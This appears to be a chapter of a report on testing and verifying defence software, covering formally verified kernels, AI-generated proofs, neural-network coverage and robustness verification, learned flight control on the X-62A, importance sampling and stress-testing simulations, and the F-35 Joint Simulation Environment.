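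The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, hired hackers showed in 2013 that they could crash or divert Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Boeing's engineers then divided the software on the helicopter's mission computer into compartments and used seL4 to keep them apart. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while attackers targeted it through its camera software and an infected USB stick. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

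DARPA's *HACMS* adds that the hackers had earlier tried for six weeks to break in and failed. The agency then gave them control of the camera compartment, and they could not get out of it. On a small quadcopter used earlier in the programme, researchers had rewritten about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* reports that the project covering these aircraft cost US$18 million over four and a half years.

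*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* makes more careful claims than DARPA's account, which states that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera compartment. The paper reports that much of the helicopter's software had no proof, and that the argument connecting the kernel's proofs to the security of the whole system was still informal. The proofs also did not cover information leaks through timing, and reasoning about several trusted components running at once remained a major difficulty.

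A verified kernel helps a weapon tester mainly by leaving fewer interactions to consider. In the battery, it could prevent a faulty map display from overwriting the controller's memory, whatever order the two programs ran in. It would not prevent the height fault or the crossed messages, because both involve channels that the designers deliberately left open.

DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. According to Collins Aerospace slides (2024), a successor programme, PROVERS, aims to make proof usable by ordinary defence programmers and let them update proofs gradually as software changes.

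### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs became much easier in 2026. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model that an organisation can run on its own computers, and it proved 341 of 660 important theorems about seL4, or 52 per cent. The previous best result was 27 per cent, on a smaller set. Other models still performed poorly on this kind of work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes failed attempts to prove a typical seL4 theorem, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker.

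*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, July 2026) reported complete success on a harder target, Iris, a library for proving properties of programs that run at the same time and share memory. The researchers deleted the human proofs of 4,257 of its theorems and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write new ones. After each failed attempt, the proof checker returned the faulty step and what remained to be proved.

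The agent proved all 4,257 theorems in about 380 hours of model computing time, an average of just over five minutes each. It proved 79 per cent at the first attempt, and no theorem needed more than 28 retries. It also proved all 217 theorems in a set covering the standard libraries of the programming language Rust, including the libraries that coordinate programs running at once.

The checker rejects any proof with a wrong step, so users need only make sure that the proof establishes the right statement, without having to trust the AI's reasoning. Kan and colleagues therefore blocked commands that skip a proof, and rejected attempts that added assumptions or altered a theorem.

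The human proofs of Iris are public, so the model may have learned from them. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial cases, the model's proofs differed from the human ones. The agent also proved 72 theorems that had no earlier proof in Lean, a different proof language, though the original library already had proofs of related results.

A more important limitation for weapon software is that people had already chosen the definitions and knew the theorems were true. New software usually contains faults, so its engineers will try to prove some statements that are false, and they must find out why. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a closer test of new work, in which Claude Code proved from scratch that one stage of a compiler, a program that translates code, works correctly. The researchers guided it and reviewed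 the results but wrote none of the proof.

The seL4 work is the closest of these results to flight software, because the same kernel flew on the helicopter. But the model was proving theorems that people had already proved, not verifying a new flight program. Secrecy may also slow military use, because a contractor may have to run the AI on its own closed network. In Kan and colleagues' comparison, models that anyone can download completed 40 short proofs but often failed on proofs longer than about 50 lines.

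Repairs could take much less work if proofs were quick to write. Rushby warned in 1991 that redoing a proof after a change could take as much effort as writing the original. If a change to the battery's software invalidated 200 proofs, an AI agent could replace them in about 18 hours, assuming each took as long as the average Iris theorem.

An AI tool that searches for flaws might read the firing program and report that the messages can cross, which an engineer could confirm by delaying one of them. The tool might also compare every pair of the battery's interface documents, and one pair would reveal the height fault. If there are 300 documents, there are 44,850 pairs, too many for most engineering teams to compare but not for software. As with STPA, the value of a search that finds no faults depends on what share of such faults the tool usually catches.

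### Choosing what to prove

No matter how easy proofs become, engineers still have to decide what to prove. Even if they proved that the radar, the data link and the controller each met its specification, the height fault would remain.

A proof about the whole battery could expose the fault, provided the specifications state what each height is measured against. The engineers would then be unable to prove that a friendly drone always matches its listed flight. But if they treat both heights as plain numbers, the proof checker cannot detect that the heights have different reference points.

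The proof about cancelled engagements would also not rule out the track-number fault. When the radar gives a drone a new track number, the controller opens a new engagement that nobody has cancelled. The operator needed the engineers to prove a property of aircraft rather than of engagement numbers. An AI model could help draft a better specification, but people would still have to judge whether it describes what the users need.

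Proof can replace testing where engineers can state the property exactly and establish that the model matches the software. For the crossed messages, proof is far better than hoping that they cross during one of 60 live trials. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* points out that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so engineers can concentrate on checking them. For example, the battery's testers could restart the firing processor in the middle of an engagement and measure how long cancellations take to arrive when the network is busy.

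The image classifier is a harder case, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a friendly drone.

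## Testing machine-learning perception and control

Nobody can define a friendly drone in pixels, so engineers train a classifier on examples. The classifier is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations that depend on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers collect thousands of pictures, people label them, and a training program adjusts the parameters until the classifier's answers mostly match the labels. Testers then measure its accuracy on labelled pictures that the engineers kept out of training.

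Labelled pictures are a weak substitute for a specification because they do not show which features should determine the answer. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a hypothetical vehicle whose vision software has learned to stop for any object of a certain shade of red, whatever its shape. Such software would pass any test in which only stop signs were that colour. According to the guidebook, engineers may be unable to evaluate the learned rule directly, because it depends on the training data as well as the design and code.

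Branch coverage doesn't help much either. A typical classifier does the same arithmetic on every picture, so the first test picture already runs nearly all of its code. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker point out in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (2021) that data in effect program a neural network, so testers need to measure whether the data are adequate.

A list of factors cannot fully describe the inputs. VGG16, a well-known image classifier, takes 150,528 numbers as input for each picture. If each number can have 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits. Two pictures can match on all 12 of the battery's test factors but differ in the drone's angle and the shape of the clouds behind it.

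Repairs to a classifier are also harder to contain. A programmer who corrects the height comparison changes a few lines and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Engineers repair a classifier by retraining it, which can change every parameter, and each parameter affects the answers to many pictures. If retraining cuts the errors on 10,000 test pictures from 100 to 80, the new classifier may have corrected 60 old errors and introduced 40 new ones. Testers should therefore compare the two versions picture by picture before giving any weight to trials of the old one.

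Some future systems may keep learning after they enter service. The guidebook warns that a test of such a system shows only how it performs at the time of the test. If the system mostly encounters common situations, further learning may also erase what it knew about rare but important ones.

### Neuron coverage

In 2017 researchers proposed a replacement for branch coverage. A neuron is one of the small calculating units in a network, and it is active when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates:

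neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test input / all neurons

Unlike code coverage, the share of neurons activated varies from one test set to another. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated between 58 and 84 per cent of the neurons in three networks, while a test set for detecting malicious files activated all of them.

Later studies found that a high coverage score is weak evidence that the tests find faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its result in its title. Robustness here means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets exposed. One newer measure, which scores how unusual the test inputs are compared with the training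 data, rose with the number of faults in only three of 30 configurations. The study concluded that coverage measures are "not a good indicator of fault detection".

Researchers have also used coverage to generate tests by searching for inputs that activate new neurons. Yan and colleagues found that this exposed fewer defects than gradient-based methods, which calculate the small change to an input that would push the network hardest towards a wrong answer. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) found that retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had exposed. Coverage-driven tests may therefore still be worth running to find defects, even if the coverage score is poor evidence that a network is safe.

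A plausible reason for the weak results is that neuron coverage counts neurons individually, not in combination. Suppose some neurons respond to friendly markings and others to a banking aircraft. Pictures of level friendly drones and banking attack drones would activate both groups, so neuron coverage would count all of these neurons as covered. The tests would still not include a banking friendly drone, which the classifier might misclassify.

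### Comparing training data with conditions of use

The guidebook uses "coverage" more broadly, to mean the range of conditions under which testers understand a system's behaviour. These conditions include weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly units, and the guidebook estimates that they could easily form billions or trillions of combinations. Engineers often have no physical model to predict how a learned component will behave between tested conditions, so the guidebook calls for comprehensive testing of the whole system.

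Testers can narrow the search by checking which combinations the training data lacked. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the counting behind covering arrays to compare two sets of data. Let *S* be the set of t-way combinations in the training data and *T* the set in the conditions of use. The share of combinations in use that training left out is

|*T* \ *S*| / |*T*|

where *T* \ *S* means the combinations that are in *T* but not in *S*. A result of 0 means that training included every combination, and 1 means that it included none.

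Suppose the battery's training pictures show friendly drones flying level in front of both sky and hills, and attack drones flying level and banking in front of sky only. In use, the camera then sees a friendly drone banking in front of a hill. Training included friendly drones in front of hills, but no banking friendly drones and nothing banking in front of hills. Two of the picture's three pairs of conditions are therefore missing from training, so the measure is two thirds. The lack of banking friendly drones is especially worrying because every banking drone in training was hostile, so the classifier may have learned to treat banking itself as a sign of an attack.

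*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) describes a real case of this kind. A classifier meant to distinguish huskies from wolves had learned to detect snow, because its training pictures lacked huskies in snow.

The best-known test of the measure used a classifier that had to detect aircraft in satellite images of California. When trained on images from the south, it lost accuracy in the north, but when trained on images from the north, it did not lose accuracy in the south. A shortage of training images cannot explain this, because *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* reports 21,151 images in the southern set and only 10,849 in the northern one. The measure, which is the share of combinations in the other region's images that were missing from the training images, was 2 per cent for training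 in the north and 12 per cent for training in the south.

This is only one pair of regions, and a random guess would have picked the worse direction half the time. In a more practical test, Lanus, Lee and Freeman found that retraining with a few images chosen to fill the gaps improved accuracy more than retraining with the same number chosen at random. In an experiment on RarePlanes, another collection of aircraft images, the training data's coverage of landscape type and hour of day clearly mattered, but they found no detectable effect from its coverage of camera angle. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that the usefulness of such measures depends heavily on the dataset.

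Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that one test with the right combination can expose a fault in ordinary software, but a neural network learns from repetition. A single picture of a banking friendly drone among a million others may not influence the classifier at all. In a pilot study on a public dataset, they counted how often each combination appeared and measured how uneven counts affected several classical machine-learning methods. The unevenness sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it. Standard rankings of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it.

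A network can also handle some combinations absent from its training data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with captions, on combinations of objects that had never appeared together in the training data. How often the objects had appeared separately predicted how well the models did. A missing combination is therefore a good reason to stage a trial, but it does not show that the classifier will fail.

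The conditions of use include the state of the equipment. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated lens and camera connected to an object detector. The researchers damaged pixels, dimmed the image as a worn lens would, and doubled or halved the resolution. These hardware changes altered the detector's performance, although its software stayed the same. The battery's testers should therefore repeat some trials with an old lens and treat a new camera as a change to the classifier.

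### From errors per picture to errors per encounter

Accuracy figures count pictures, but the battery's requirement counts encounters. Suppose the classifier mislabels a friendly aircraft as hostile in one picture in 100. The engineers add a rule that the controller may fire only if the classifier labels the aircraft hostile in at least six of ten camera frames. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of six or more would be

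Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(10−*k*), for *k* from 6 to 10, ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one encounter in five billion.

But most causes of error last longer than one frame. If low sun dazzles the camera in one frame, it will probably do so in all ten. Suppose this happens in one encounter in 200 and spoils every frame, while the remaining errors are scattered at random. The classifier still mislabels about one frame in 100, but it fails in about one encounter in 200, which is about 25 million times the rate calculated by assuming independent errors.

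The same cause can also affect more than one sensor. Because of the height fault, a friendly drone has neither a radio reply nor a match on the flight list in one encounter in 2,000, leaving the camera as the last safeguard. But the reply is missing because the drone is banking, which also gives the camera an unfamiliar outline. The table compares three assumptions about the classifier's errors, all consistent with 99 per cent accuracy on pictures.

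| Cause of the classifier's errors | Chance of at least six wrong frames when the drone has no other identification | Wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors in each frame | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 10 trillion encounters |
| Low sun, unrelated to banking | 1 in 200 | 1 in 400,000 encounters |
| Banking, which misleads the classifier half the time | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4,000 encounters |

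If banking is the cause, the battery exceeds its permitted rate by two and a half times, even though the camera check looked almost perfect. Testers can look for the problem by locking the weapons, flying a friendly drone through steep turns, and recording the labels and radio replies together.

Correlated errors also reduce the amount of evidence in a test set. Suppose *n* pictures come in groups of *m* from the same encounter, and the errors within a group have a correlation of *ρ*. For estimating the average error rate, they are worth only

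*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent pictures. In the low-sun example *ρ* is about 0.5, so 10,000 pictures from 1,000 encounters are worth about 1,800. Testers would learn more from new encounters than from extra frames of the same ones.

A second classifier might not solve the problem, because different networks can fail on the same pictures. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) used composite pictures to find pairings of foreground and background that classifiers handled badly. The researchers chose the hardest pairing before they drew a new set of photographs. On those photographs, it reduced accuracy by 7.1 percentage points compared with random pairings, and the effect carried over to other classifiers. Classifiers with more varied sources of training data were less affected. The experiment used still photographs, so it doesn't show how long such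 errors last in video. The result is still a reason not to multiply two classifiers' error rates as if their errors were independent.

### What proofs about neural networks can establish

A proof tool can analyse the network's arithmetic instead of sampling its answers. The property it most often tries to prove is local robustness, which means that no small change to one particular picture can change its label. If *x* is the original picture and *x*′ the altered one, the tool must show that

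if |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*, then label(*x*′) = label(*x*)

The number *ε* is the largest change allowed in any pixel value.

There are too many altered pictures to try, so the tool calculates a range that must contain each neuron's output. In many networks, a neuron passes on a positive value unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, a tiny network might take an input *x* between −1 and 1, have two neurons, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), and output *a* + *b*. Engineers might want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the first calculation shows only that the sum is at most 2.

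The tool then splits the problem into two cases. When *x* is positive, *b* is zero, and when *x* is negative, *a* is zero. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property. A network with 300 such neurons could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, so researchers work on calculating tighter ranges that need fewer splits.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools verify neural networks. The main track contained 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winning tool solved 3,164, proving the required property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The next table lists some of the networks and what the tools had to prove about them.

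| Network | Parameters | What the proof would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set limits, described by two to six variables |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements |
| Classifiers for small pictures in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Slight changes to one picture |
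| VGG16 | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of one picture |

The larger networks had to satisfy much narrower properties. Each ACAS Xu network has only 300 neurons, and its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can specify what it must do across ranges of flight conditions. Nobody can specify in the same way what every picture of a friendly drone looks like. One group of problems in the competition involved camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which change the picture far less than a banking drone or a low sun does.

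It is difficult to prove that a network will still label a picture correctly after even a small change. The competition included networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible. One of them labelled 83.5 per cent of small test pictures correctly, and a tool could prove that 66.0 per cent would keep their correct label if each pixel value changed by up to 2 on a scale of 255. For changes of up to 8, a network with the same layout labelled only 57.2 per cent correctly, and proofs were possible for only 35.5 per cent. For the battery, a proof of this kind could show that slight sensor noise will not cause a friendly drone in one particular picture to be labelled hostile.

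The organisers also counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner. They hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, like those that provers for ordinary software produce, but they do not yet do so. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers counted none of its results as incorrect. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, the programming agent that also proved the Iris theorems.

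### Learned control

A learned controller affects its own later inputs because it acts on the world between one input and the next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one frame doesn't change what the camera records in the next. Suppose the battery used a learned program to point its camera, and the aircraft stayed near the centre of the picture in the training recordings. If the program turns the camera slightly too far, the aircraft moves towards the edge, a position that was rare in training, so the program's next correction is likely to be worse.

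Suppose the program makes 100 corrections in an encounter, each with a one in 1,000 chance of starting an error. If an error affected only one correction, the expected number of bad corrections would be 0.1. If the program never recovered from its first error, the expected number would be

Σ (1 − 0.999^*j*), for *j* from 1 to 100, ≈ 4.9

or nearly 50 times as many. A test that replayed recorded video could not reveal the difference, because the picture would not move when the program turned the camera. Testers need a simulation that responds to the program's actions, or trials with the real equipment.

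Proof can help with very simple control tasks. Some tasks in the 2026 competition were to determine whether a system that starts in a safe state will always stay in one. A proof of this covers the effects of the controller's own actions, but only if the model of the system's motion is accurate. The tasks had at most six variables, far fewer than are needed to describe an aircraft in combat.

### The X-62A test aircraft

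The most prominent flight tests of learned control used the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, AI agents flew it in simulated dogfights against F-16s with human pilots.

The agents flew in simulators before flying the aircraft. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in early flights but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". According to Edwards Air Force Base, the teams started with defensive manoeuvres to build up safety and held the first dogfights against human pilots less than a year after installing the agents.

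The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the aircraft made 21 flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023, and that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code, or nearly 5,000 per flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory says engineers could switch between the software of two research programmes in minutes, and that pilots sometimes tested both within hours.

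Human pilots were the main safeguard. FlightGlobal reports that a safety pilot is always aboard when the aircraft flies autonomously, and that none had to intervene in the dogfights. In May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the front seat while agents responded to a simulated threat, and neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

The flights are good evidence that a careful team can test fast-changing learned software in the air without an accident, but much weaker evidence that any one version is reliable. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software and none had needed an intervention, the zero-failure formula would rule out only failure rates above about 13 per cent per flight. In fact, the software changed so often that the final version may have flown only once.

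A later campaign, HAVE HEAT, combined learned control with a live sensor. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, in which an infrared sensor gave an agent the target's position in real time. The engineers added outside software, safety constraints and new hardware within three months. Planned upgrades include a modern radar and more computing power. Each new sensor adds its own errors to the control loop. A late or false position could make the agent turn, which could make the next position harder to measure.

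Combat drones have no safety pilot aboard. On the XQ-58A, a remote pilot could switch the agent off, but an enemy may jam the radio link. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center used STPA in a preliminary study of when an uncrewed aircraft could safely disengage its AI. The researchers considered electronic attack, spoofed sensors and lost communications, and proposed backup systems, better operator displays and tests against simulated enemies. Switching off the agent is safe only if something else can fly the aircraft, so a combat drone needs a simpler backup controller and a monitor that triggers the switch to it.

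## How far large-scale simulation closes the gap

A simulated encounter uses no aircraft, ammunition or range time, so the battery's testers could run far more than 60. If one processor takes a minute to simulate a one-minute encounter, 10,000 processors would complete 100 million encounters in about a week. If none ended in a wrongful engagement, the zero-failure formula would put the simulated failure rate below one in 33 million, more than 3,000 times lower than the requirement allows.

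Testers can use a large number of simulated runs to estimate the failure rate by letting conditions arise as often as they do in real use and counting the failures. They can also steer the simulation towards failures, which exposes faults sooner but does not by itself show how often those faults would cause failures in real use.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling combines the two approaches. Testers make dangerous conditions more common than they really are, then correct for this when they calculate the rate. Let P(x) be the probability of encounter x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the simulation. After n simulated encounters, the estimated failure rate is

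(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is 1 if encounter i ended in a failure and 0 if it did not. The ratio P/Q is a weight, which makes a failure count for less if the testers made its conditions more common.

To look for the height fault, suppose the testers raise the share of encounters on high ground from one in ten to one in two, and the share with a missing friendly reply from one in 200 to one in two. The fault then causes a failure in a quarter of the runs, and each failure has a weight of

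(0.1 / 0.5) × (0.005 / 0.5) = 0.002

In 1,000 runs the testers would see about 250 failures. Multiplying that number by 0.002 and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of one in 2,000, with a typical error of about 5.5 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 666,000 runs to be as precise. With only 1,000 ordinary runs, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

The method works so well here because the testers happened to emphasise the right conditions. Suppose they instead used high ground in only one run in 1,000 and left the missing replies at their natural rate. The fault would then cause a failure once in 200,000 runs. The formula would still be right on average, because each failure would have a weight of 100, but 1,000 runs would have a 99.5 per cent chance of giving an estimate of zero.

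Testers must also know P, the frequency of each condition in real use. If friendly replies actually go missing in one encounter in 50, the true failure rate is four times the estimate, and more runs will not correct the error. The problem is worse in combat, where the enemy chooses some of the conditions and nobody has a record of those choices. Reporting a separate failure rate for each enemy tactic would be more honest than combining the rates using invented frequencies.

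### Adaptive stress testing

If the testers do not know which conditions are dangerous, a program can search for them. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced one such method in 2015 and described it more fully in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get a high score. Here the program controls the simulation's random events, such as sensor noise and pilots' manoeuvres. Its score rises when it causes a failure and falls when a run ends far from one.

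It also loses points for using unlikely events. The penalty comes from the logarithm of each event's probability, given what has already happened, and these logarithms add up along a run:

log P(whole run) = Σ log P(event at step t)

The failure with the highest score is therefore the most likely one the program has found. This scoring prevents the program from reporting only absurd failures, such as every sensor going wrong at once.

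The researchers applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that also includes the ACAS Xu networks. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation seldom produces one, because the system prevents most of them. The search did significantly better than random simulation, both at finding near-collisions and at finding likely ones. It required control of the simulator's random numbers but no access to the system's internals.

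A later version simulated ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. The battery's testers could compare each software update with the previous version in the same way.

Such a search depends on a good measure of how close a run came to failure. For aircraft, the distance between them is an obvious choice. For the battery, the testers might measure how far the height comparison is from rejecting a friendly flight. With the controller's 150-metre tolerance, the margin is 130 metres at the 20-metre site and 30 metres at the 120-metre site. The shrinking margin would steer the program towards higher sites, and it would soon find the fault. If the testers scored only whether the battery fired, the program would have nothing to guide it until it happened to combine high ground with a missing reply.

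A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the weapon may be safe or the search may have covered the wrong scenarios. Testers have no equivalent of the zero-failure formula for calculating how much confidence they have gained.

### Learned traffic

Feng and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), combined a learned search with importance sampling. They trained the simulated cars around a driverless car to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to cause a crash. Most moments on the road are uneventful and add little to training, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined the critical moments together. They then weighted the results to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic.

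This *Nature* study reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The researchers also drove a real automated car on test tracks while its software responded to simulated traffic, so a collision with another car could do no damage.

A speed-up of that size would reduce the battery's 30,000 trials to 30 or fewer, but only for dangers that the simulated traffic can provoke. The learned traffic makes crashes more common by creating conflicts between vehicles, so it would not help expose a fault like the F-22's at the International Date Line, which involved no other aircraft. For faults of that kind, each trial would still count as only one.

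Military testers also use simulation simply to run more trials. *Weapon Systems Testing*, a December 2025 report from the US Congress's watchdog, the GAO, describes digital models the Army's test command has built of its vehicle ranges. Officials said they could run far more iterations with the models than on a physical range, and could include weather not present on the day of a live test.

### The limit set by live comparisons

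A simulation can reveal an interaction that nobody anticipated, provided it models the behaviors that interact. For example, if it includes both the radar's renumbering of lost tracks and the operator's stop command, some of its millions of runs will combine the two and reveal the track-number fault.

The same simulation cannot reveal the height fault if it takes both heights from one number. A hundred million runs would then show no failures from this fault, even though it causes a failure in one of every 2,000 real encounters.

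Testers can look for such errors by staging live encounters, repeating them in the simulation and comparing the results. Let d be the share of real encounters in which the weapon and the simulation would behave differently. A real failure must either appear in the simulation too or be one of these differences, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

The 100 million simulated encounters put the first term below one in 33 million. But if the testers use all 60 live trials for comparisons and find no differences, d could still be as high as 4.9 per cent. The upper limit on the sum is therefore about 4.9 per cent, the same as the 60 trials gave without simulation, and another billion simulated encounters would barely change it.

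This limit assumes the worst case, in which every difference leads to a wrongful engagement, but most differences would probably be harmless. If engineers could show that no more than one difference in 100 would lead to a wrongful engagement, the limit would fall to about one in 2,000, still five times the permitted rate. About 300 clean comparisons would then be enough to meet the requirement. The figure of one in 100 would be hard to justify, though, because nobody has seen the differences that matter most.

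The testers can learn more from each live trial by comparing measurements as well as decisions. On the coastal range, 20 metres above the sea, the battery and the simulation would both hold fire on a friendly drone. But the real radar would measure heights 20 metres greater than those on the flight list, while the simulated heights would match the list. If the radar's random error is typically 30 metres, the testers could not detect this difference from one trial. Averaging over 60 independent trials would reduce the error to about four metres, small enough for them to detect the 20-metre difference.

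The engineers could still wrongly conclude that the radar reads 20 metres too high and add this error to the simulation. The simulation would then match every coastal trial but miss the fault on the plateau, where the offset is 600 metres. Before adjusting a simulation to fit live data, engineers should find the cause of the difference or repeat the comparison somewhere else.

### Running the real software

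Engineers can reduce the number of possible differences between a simulation and the weapon by running the weapon's real software inside the simulation. They then don't have to describe how the controller handles a lost track or a missing reply. The simulation also contains any undocumented behaviour in the software, including mistakes that a model written from the specification would leave out.

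How much large-scale simulation helps depends on which parts of the real software it runs. If the engineers run only the controller and feed it heights they have calculated themselves, they may give both heights the same reference and so hide the mismatch. If they also run the radar and data-link software, and supply simulated radar echoes and real flight-list files, the mismatch will appear even if no one suspects it.

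Finding timing faults also requires real processors. A simulation that kept the AFTI/F-16's three computers in step, for example, would have removed the cause of their failure. But real processors have to run in real time, so one laboratory copy of the battery could complete only 1,440 one-minute encounters a day. At that rate, 30,000 encounters would take three weeks and 100 million would take 190 years. Testers therefore have to balance realism against the number of runs, and will usually want some of each.

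DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees and independently judges operational tests, describes this kind of testing in the *Director's Introduction* to its 2023 report. The US Army fed simulated targets into live Patriot air-defence batteries with their crews at the controls. The batteries faced missile, cyber and electronic attacks at the same time, which would be very hard to arrange on a test range. Such a test includes the real software and operators, but the simulated targets still depend on someone's model of an attack.

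### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) was meant to make up for a shortage of realistic air defences on US test ranges, rather than a shortage of trials. Testers had to show that the F-35 stealth fighter could fight through modern air defences, and the test programme had 16 devices that imitated modern air-defence radars. DOT&E concluded in its 2020 report that only the JSE, or actual combat against a similarly advanced enemy, could test the aircraft adequately. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* also notes that both US and enemy weapons now need more airspace than the available ranges have, and that security prevents testers from demonstrating some capabilities in the open.

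In the JSE, pilots sit in simulated cockpits and fly against digital aircraft and missile batteries. Its central component, "F-35 in a Box", uses the same software as the aircraft's radar, cameras, radios and electronic warfare system, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*. This software includes the programs that combine readings from several sensors to identify a target, and it runs on a real F-35 processor.

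The JSE was due by the end of 2017, but the scored trials did not begin until September 2023, partly because of a dispute over who owned the software. Lockheed said it had paid for parts of F-35 in a Box itself and wanted licence fees, while the programme office said the government had already paid for everything. They agreed a licence for the trials, but the F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) told Congress that the litigation lasted nearly five years before a settlement in March 2024.

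Another cause was the simulator's complexity. In 2020 DOT&E reported persistent problems with how several of the simulator's models interacted. Separate teams found these problems hard to solve while the pandemic kept them from travelling. A simulator built from many models can have interaction faults, just as a weapon can. Such a fault might create a failure that the real aircraft would not have, or hide one that it would have.

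Accreditation is the official decision that a simulation is accurate enough for a stated use. The 2022 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* describes how the JSE team first assembled evidence for each component, then checked that the models interacted correctly. By October 2022, the accrediting authority had rated 74 per cent of the component packages as likely to pass. According to the Air Force's operational test centre, AFOTEC, the F-35 test team proposed a "non-traditional" approach late that year. Its members joined the people validating the simulator and took over managing the project.

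This sped up the work, but it also meant that the people waiting to use the simulator were helping to show that it was ready, which made DOT&E's separate review important. The programme's executive committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. The 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* records 65 known deficiencies remaining in the F-35 model, the simulated battlespace and the models of other friendly and enemy systems. DOT&E examined the workarounds and judged that the tests would be adequate.

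The team finished on 21 September, after 64 trials.

| Mission | Trials |
|---|---|
| Defending against enemy aircraft | 11 |
| Defending against cruise missiles | 22 |
| Attacking enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences | 31 |

Trials in the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) made up 42 per cent of all mission trials in the F-35's initial operational test, but the public does not know what they showed. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, issued a classified report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production the next month. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained a redacted version of the report, but its *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* says the redactions hide the overall conclusions. The *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's 2024 annual report states that the JSE "enabled adequate testing of the F-35",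 but that does not show how well the aircraft performed.

The JSE greatly widened the range of conditions that testers could stage, but 64 trials are hardly more than the battery's 60. Even if all 64 had been independent and free of failures, the zero-failure formula would rule out only failure rates above about 4.6 per cent per trial. The trials have to run in real time because pilots fly in them. The JSE could reveal an interaction that appears whenever many modern threats are present, but it would probably miss one that also needs an unusual coincidence.

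The trials also covered software that was already going out of date, and each new version of the aircraft needs a new model. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, from March 2026, says the programme expected to accredit the next model in early fiscal 2027, about three years after the first. The aircraft software that model represents made its first test flight in December 2021. DOT&E called it unacceptable that the programme had ordered only one more F-35 in a Box after a release due the following year.

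### What the Pentagon's testers can use

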